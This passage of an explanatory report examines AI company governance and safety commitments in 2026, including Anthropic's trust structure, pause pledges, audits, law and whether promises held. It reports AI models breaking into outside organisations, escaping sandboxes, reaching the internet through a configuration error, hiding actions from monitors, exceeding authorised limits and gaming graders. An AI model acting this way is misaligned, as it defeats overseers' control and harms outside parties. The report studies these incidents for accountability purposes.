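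### A purpose in the charter

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. In its registration statement, Anthropic gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

The public benefit corporation protects cautious directors better than it restrains reckless ones. Shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit against directors who had delayed a profitable model for the public's sake. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives the public no right to sue if directors balance profit and public benefit badly. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue. Courts will usually accept the decision if the directors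 were well informed and had no personal stake in it. The board can also end the company's public benefit status with a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

Anthropic recognised this weakness early and created a trust to address it. The company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status lets directors balance these interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public or give them the right incentives.

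### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

The trust shares control of Anthropic with a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
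| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

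Founder control is common in technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. At first the trust chose one of the company's five directors, and this was to rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. They choose new trustees in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in June 2026.

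Suppose the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release. They can't forbid the release, and they can't dismiss the chief executive either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the four directors they chose, or replace them with others who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three and order a delay or appoint a new chief executive. To do this in time, the trustees would need to learn of the danger well before the release. The 2023 design entitles them to advance notice of certain major board decisions, but executives could release a model without a board vote.

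The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. On 7 October 2026, LessWrong user loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The founders control their Class F share by majority vote, so any four of them can cast 50.1% of the votes on general matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Reports differ on when the share expires. Lichtenberg writes that it expires once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, while Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* says it expires about three years after the number falls below three.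 After the share expires, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups elected in different years, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

It isn't clear who would win if the founders and the trust disagreed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique of the terms that applied before the listing, warned that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees would do this through their Class E shares, which they receive mostly in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

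### Control and purpose

Anthropic's structure is very good at stopping investors from forcing the company to abandon its purpose. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they generally couldn't affect a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". But the founders could use their 50.1% of the votes just as effectively to drop a precaution. A control structure determines whose judgement counts, so it protects a purpose only as long as those people still believe in it and see the danger.

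The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of them, including some options. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of it, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their financial motive to rush, but a founder who plans to give away $16 billion still has a reason to want a high share price.

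The trustees have no such stake, but they may find it harder to judge the danger. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty. The other four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist who advises the government, and Bernanke. They know a lot about institutions and science, but none of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. The trustees depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what its models can do. A trustee who had spent years testing models would help them know what to ask.

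Control also depends on people who hold no formal power. OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to fire Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A board with the power to dismiss a chief executive still can't make the researchers stay. Anthropic's trust would be in a stronger position if employees knew in advance what would lead it to act and agreed with those reasons.

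### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own rules would allow it.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. One condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, not its shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. The attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. They represent the public and own no shares, and Anthropic's structure gives nobody a similar role.

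But the Foundation is less independent of OpenAI's business than Anthropic's trustees are of Anthropic's. Nearly all of its first directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. Its wealth is mostly in OpenAI shares, so a delay that cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the Foundation about $26 billion that it could have spent on medical research or other charitable work. Its directors might sincerely believe that the money would do more good than the delay.

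### Pledges to stop

A firm can also write down in advance what will trigger a pause, as OpenAI did for models at the Critical level. This lets the firm have part of the argument before anyone's bonus depends on the answer. Executives who want to go ahead then have to claim that the model is below the threshold or admit that they are changing the rule.

The weakness is that OpenAI runs every part of the process and can rewrite the framework. It provides no penalty for a breach, so any penalty has to come from the law or from outsiders who notice the breach.

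Some pledges also depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, and conclude that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 so that it no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

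These clauses have a reasonable basis, since a pause that only sends customers to a reckless rival may achieve little. A narrow promise that a company will keep is also more useful than an unconditional one that everyone expects it to break. But the clauses release developers from their promises when the race is close, which is when executives are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted such clauses, the least careful one could lower the standard for all the others.

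A better clause would require someone outside the company to confirm what the rival had done. It would also limit how far the company could relax its own protections. For instance, if a rival released a model with no protection against hacking, OpenAI might be justified in loosening its own protection against hacking, but not its protection against biological weapons.

### Promises about winning

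In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

In the race model, this promise would do a lot of good if rivals believed it, because the leader would no longer have to cut precautions to stay ahead. But only OpenAI can invoke the promise, and no outsider can enforce it. OpenAI also decides which projects are close enough and careful enough to deserve its help. Each leading developer tends to think it is more responsible than the others, so OpenAI could sincerely conclude that no rival qualified.

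In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed the windfall clause, the profit-sharing agreement that lowered the risk in the race model. It would apply only to profits above an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's output. If world output were $120 trillion, that level would be $1.2 trillion. A developer that had promised half of any profit above it would owe $400 billion on a profit of $2 trillion.

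The promise costs a company almost nothing to make, because such profits are very unlikely. Unlike the charter's promise, it could be a contract that lets the recipients sue for the money and that the company couldn't change without their consent. But a company with $2 trillion in annual profit could afford a long court battle, and it might already have moved the profit to a subsidiary that had promised nothing. The contract would need to cover the whole group of companies and any buyer of its technology.

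### Outside checks

All of these promises work better if someone other than the chief executive can check whether the company keeps them. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts in spring 2023 on which checks and other safety practices AI developers should adopt. Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered, about half of them from AI developers. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

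| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pausing development if tests find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| A risk committee on the board | 1.4 |
| An internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Outside audits of how the company governs itself | 1.3 |
| Scrutiny by other developers | 0.7 |
| Telling other developers before a release | 0.4 |

All 50 practices received positive average scores, but the scores reflect the wording of the questions as much as the merits of the practices. The survey described each practice in general terms, without a price or a date. Experts can more easily agree that developers should commission audits than that an auditor should be able to delay a $10 billion release for three months. The researchers also chose whom to survey, mostly people with a record in AI safety and governance.

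Experts from the developers gave pausing an average of 1.4, while the other experts gave it 1.9. The gap could easily be chance in such a small sample, but we would expect one if people were less keen on rules they would have to follow. Two respondents suggested adding a promise to merge with or assist a rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter.

In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that any developer had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both as directors. Such a committee can ask for evidence before the full board decides, but it depends on what managers tell it.

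Internal auditors check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules, and they should report to the board rather than to the managers they check. An auditor at OpenAI might have asked in early 2026 whether the safeguards on its public products also covered its tests. A chief executive can still leave the audit team understaffed, so the board should control the team's budget and appoint its head.

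Outside auditors are more independent, but their clients usually choose and pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

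AI models are harder to measure than smoke, but AI developers could copy the arrangement. They could pay into a shared fund, and an independent body could assign auditors, pay them from the fund, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer, can see more than an auditor who visits before a release. They can watch training and internal tests, where the 2026 break-ins began. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the operator can neither choose nor remove them. But an AI developer can dismiss evaluators it invites, unless their contract prevents it. The contract should also let them publish serious concerns without the company's approval, after removing trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

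Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do. California's Senate Bill 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned that a customer was misusing a model would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower laws.

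### Promises made together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each promised to define the risks it considered intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't reduce them enough. A joint promise reduces companies' fear of losing to less careful competitors. But the Seoul promises were in practice separate, because each company set its own thresholds, judged its own compliance and faced no penalty.

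In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more demanding arrangement with three steps in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The leading developers would host embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

The second step's chance of success would depend heavily on how many developers had to join. Suppose five developers each say that they will slow down if all the others do, and each is 90% likely to join, independently of the others. All five would join only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the agreement needed only four of the five, it would take effect about 92% of the time. One developer could then stay out and race ahead, so the other four would also need a plan for dealing with it, such as asking governments to extend the limits to everyone.

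On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also promised to appoint an overseer, who would give employees and auditors someone to complain to. The Seoul agreement had no such person. A company can still withdraw from the accord.

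### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If five developers agreed not to release better models until next summer, they would be limiting what customers could buy, as a cartel does. The government could prosecute or sue them, and customers could claim three times their losses.

Firms that agree to limit competition might break competition law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't allow the defence that competition is itself harmful.

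Developers can usually share research on safeguards, warn each other about attacks and develop common tests without breaking competition law, and this covers much of what they need to do together. Each can also decide on its own to delay a model. The legal risk grows when they agree on release dates, prices or how much computing power to use. Competition authorities might also object if OpenAI kept its promise to assist a rival, because the two leading developers could then be working together.

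Developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, but customers could still sue whatever it answered. Congress could exempt agreements on catastrophic risk from competition law. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve some voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against competition claims. Governments could instead set the limits themselves, so that companies wouldn't need an agreement.

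Developers sometimes have an interest in exaggerating the legal risk because it gives them a reason to do nothing. They could draft an agreement, publish it and ask the government for an exemption. Drafting it would also show whether they could agree.

### How nuclear operators learned to inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people outside the plant received much radiation, but the accident threatened the whole industry. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year, and every one of them joined.

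About every two years, a team from the institute spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching operators work and examining records. Some team members come from other companies' plants, so they know which shortcuts to look for. The institute grades the plant from one (excellent) to five and gives its findings to the company in confidence. It then discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how much executives hated getting a bad grade in front of their peers.

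Embarrassment wasn't always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Plant owners also have a financial reason to listen, because their mutual insurer requires them to be members of the institute and considers its grades when setting premiums.

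The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. But the institute's inspections went beyond those rules, and operators kept paying for them.

AI developers share one of the conditions that made this work. Nuclear operators knew that a disaster at the worst plant could close every plant, and Anthropic has warned investors of a similar danger from an incident at any developer. But the differences are large. In 1979 most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without risking their customers. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Nuclear operators also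 had a regulator that could shut a plant, which made the institute's advice hard to ignore.

The survey suggests that developers may be more open to mutual inspection than outsiders. Experts at developers rated it 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The outsiders may have feared that companies would go easy on each other, but the survey didn't collect reasons. A joint institute with its own full-time inspectors would reduce both problems. It could give each developer a detailed private report and publish the grades, which would put more pressure on developers than the nuclear institute's confidential grades do.

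### When promises become law

California's Senate Bill 53 and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 turn some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. The California law requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks and bars them from making false or misleading statements about whether they do. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

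This is much better than a promise with no enforcer, but it has two gaps. First, the penalty is small relative to the possible gain. The company in the example would gain $2.1 billion by breaking its promise to delay, which equals the maximum fine for about 2,100 violations. Second, the developer writes the framework and can weaken it at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A strict promise creates more ways to break the law than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

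The European Union's AI Act sets duties that a company can't rewrite. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains in detail how to comply, but Meta has refused. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

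The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine based on that year could be at most $138 million. Based on its revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, the limit would be about $1 billion, half of what the company in the example would gain by breaking its promise. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power. The developer could lose its European sales, but the order would come too late if the model's weights had already been published.

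## Did the commitments hold when they became costly?

By late 2026, several safety commitments that had been easy for developers to make had become hard to keep. For each one, it helps to ask what the company promised, what made the promise hard to keep, what the company did, and who outside the company could check what it did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*,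 was less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

Keeping the pledge was manageable at first. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level of protections, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost. The higher levels, which it had left largely undefined, looked much harder to reach. It gave the example of a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had described as "currently not possible".

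Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, before it had needed to pause for any model. It gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, no company could provide the strictest protections by itself.

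The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

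Under the February text, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first is that Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A single competitor that has such a model but cannot make that argument would therefore release Anthropic from both promises.

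Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called such changes "moving goalposts" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. One of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's text doesn't go that far, but it does allow the company to go ahead with a model that poses a high risk in absolute terms if it argues that the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

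Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable in principle, but in the release example it favoured going ahead only if a rival would cause more than about 85% of the expected harm anyway. The new policy at least makes Anthropic do some of the work of checking whether such a condition holds. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

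The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs a clearer threshold or a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic already had such a rule and applied the stricter protections whenever it was unsure. As Anthropic says, ambiguity makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, but that isn't a reason for Anthropic to give up its own promise to stop.

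Changing the pledge openly was still better than leaving it in place and ignoring it later, because anyone can compare the two versions and see what Anthropic no longer promises. But the board had only to consult the trust before approving the change, so the pledge bound the company just until its own leaders thought it unwise.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with public safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and risk reports every three to six months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was small and poorly framed. Outsiders can therefore check Anthropic's reasoning more closely than they could in 2023. However, a bad review doesn't stop Anthropic from going ahead, because the chief executive and the official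 in charge of the policy make the final decision in most cases.

Anthropic has already changed its goals. Ten days before a May deadline for the first phase of its research into much stronger security, it postponed the deadline to the end of September. It said it was moving the staff to a broader security effort that would do more good, which may well be true. It also revised the policy three more times between April and the end of May.

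### OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team for this work, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Keeping the promise meant giving the team scarce chips that the company's other researchers and its customers also needed.

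In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. His account supports a Fortune report, based on anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%. That August, Sam Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. This was a different promise, because work by many other teams could count towards it. OpenAI published no figures that would have let outsiders check either version.

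Anthropic made no such pledge, but in September 2026 it reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation as examples of work counted as safety.

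It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic does less than a third of what OpenAI promised, but the two percentages measure different things.

| | OpenAI's pledge | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of number | A promise | A measurement |
| Percentage of what | All the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Computing power used for AI research and development |
| Work that counts | Aligning superintelligence | Alignment, interpretability, evaluation and other safety work |
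| Period | Four years | One week |

OpenAI's 20% was a share of a fixed amount of computing capacity, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company added capacity. If a company with 100 units of capacity in 2023 set aside 20 for alignment and then tripled its capacity every year, those 20 units would be 0.7% of its 2,700 units by 2026. A company could keep that promise in full and still devote a smaller share to safety than Anthropic did in July.

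Anthropic's figure also leaves out the computing power that serves its customers. If research used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety would have received 3% of the total. However, Anthropic classed work that helped safety and capability equally as part of capability, which makes its figure conservative. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's report for Bloomberg, lost these distinctions when it described the 6% to 12% as a share of the company's computing resources that went to "safety monitoring". OpenAI's 20% estimate for the cost of monitoring is unrelated to its 2023 pledge.

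Even a perfectly comparable percentage would be a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. It is better to check whether safety researchers get the computing power they ask for, which those at OpenAI reportedly did not in 2024.

Some researchers want outsiders to verify such figures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that auditors check how each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. That requires an agreed boundary between safety and capability work, and companies would have a reason to relabel their work once a limit depended on that boundary. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests counting doubtful work as capability work,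 since wrongly restricting some harmless research does less damage than leaving a loophole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* said that the company's embedded evaluators would monitor figures like these.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work, but the first reason was an attack its own agents had carried out.

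After OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to its agents, it stopped its research computers from running frontier models on any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The changes had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They also delayed safety research, which OpenAI gave priority in moving to the newly secured systems. OpenAI's rivals didn't pause too, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted its slowdown with Meta's hurry.

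The Critical threshold did lead to extra safeguards. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to it. A company without a Critical level might have fixed only the security flaw that the agents had used.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is harder to judge. It let some Astra training continue in systems that met the new standards, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by then, but it had not yet updated its framework to define them, and no outsider had the authority to decide whether they were adequate.

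Government pressure had also been building before the pause. The US administration had briefly used export controls to restrict Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model and had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to a July report by MINT Research (2026). A congressman had proposed a law requiring an AI "kill switch". This pressure probably made a pause easier to defend inside OpenAI, although the timing suggests that the break-in was the main cause.

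The September pause followed the same pattern. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and then paused training and other internal work with tools on its most capable models. It resumed the work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

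OpenAI used those 11 days well. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. One flaw they found was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web depends on, so the exercise protected other people too. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and reported no easy route they could have taken to the internet without its monitors detecting them.

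Outsiders could check part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore returned to full speed mainly on its own assurance that this was safe.

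### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

With this decision, OpenAI gave up a product, a more visible loss than the few weeks of research it gave up in the pauses. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only days before the report. A month later, Mowshowitz considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

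The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 is also the best example of OpenAI stopping before harm had occurred. OpenAI found the problem in testing, before anyone had reported an accident with the model. But it had learned which behaviour to look for from the incidents of the summer, and in June it might not have cancelled a release over the same test results. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model's own harmful actions only in general terms, with no published pass mark for staying within limits, so the company's leaders had to judge for themselves whether the results justified cancelling the release.

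The public still has to trust OpenAI's account of why it skipped GPT-6.1. A company can withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it is disappointing, or because a better one is nearly ready, and only someone with access to the test results could tell which reason mattered most. OpenAI did have a successor on the way. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes measurements OpenAI has since published of its models' progress, which include GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. If GPT-6.2 was close, OpenAI lost weeks of sales by skipping 6.1, rather than a generation of models.

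Publishing those measurements was itself a small sacrifice because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. They show how well each model predicts text after its first stage of training, and Altman hopes developers can agree on common limits based on them. But they omit later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025, so a limit based on them alone would leave a major source of progress unrestricted.

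### Anthropic's pauses, before and after July

Anthropic showed restraint in the spring of 2026, before any of its break-ins had become public. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work properly, and it threw away three days of training. By April it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that a model learns from, faster than it could check them. It then froze all changes to them for about a month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and withdrew those until it had fixed them.

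In the same period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Training continued, so this wasn't the kind of pause Anthropic had once pledged. But the change was expensive, and Anthropic made it two months after dropping that pledge, when no published commitment required it.

A later experiment suggests that the work on environments was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to satisfy a grader by breaking out of its sandbox, attacking other companies' systems and giving advice on making bioweapons. The company's ordinary models did nothing as severe in its cybersecurity simulations. Anthropic ran this experiment itself, and, as with all such tests, the model may have recognised the simulations.

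In the spring effort, Anthropic monitored some risky tests closely, but for most it reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It paid least attention to tests at outside companies, and its models broke into three organisations during those tests.

After finding those break-ins in July, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and for several weeks stopped training them in the riskier environments. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for human review. Anthropic's precautions that summer therefore followed an incident, as OpenAI's had.

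Almost everything known about the spring effort comes from a post that Anthropic published a month after disclosing the break-ins, when it had good reason to mention its earlier caution. But Anthropic also admits things in the post that a company writing only for publicity would probably have left out, such as that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about bad environments as false alarms. Anthropic has asked METR to review the incidents independently, which may show how much the spring effort achieved.

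### What compliance scores measure

Individual cases can mislead, so some researchers have scored many companies against the same list of commitments. The most careful attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examines the eight promises that the White House obtained from leading AI companies, beginning in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights from theft and sharing information about dangers.

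The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on them. A company scored a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
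| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The companies scored lowest on showing that they protected their models' weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and the average would be only 20.8% even if the other five had all scored that much.

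A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Some high scores are just as uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound, largely because those that make no such models passed automatically. Every company passed the question on reporting what its models can do, but companies readily report this anyway because it helps sell the models.

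The 30 questions also carry equal weight, so helping students learn about AI counts as much as looking for insiders who might steal a model. None of them covers what a company did when keeping a promise became expensive. OpenAI ranked first, even though the study covers the period in which it reportedly denied its alignment team the computing power it had promised. That pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments, so breaking it couldn't lower OpenAI's score.

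The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in it, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies, including Meta and xAI, an F.

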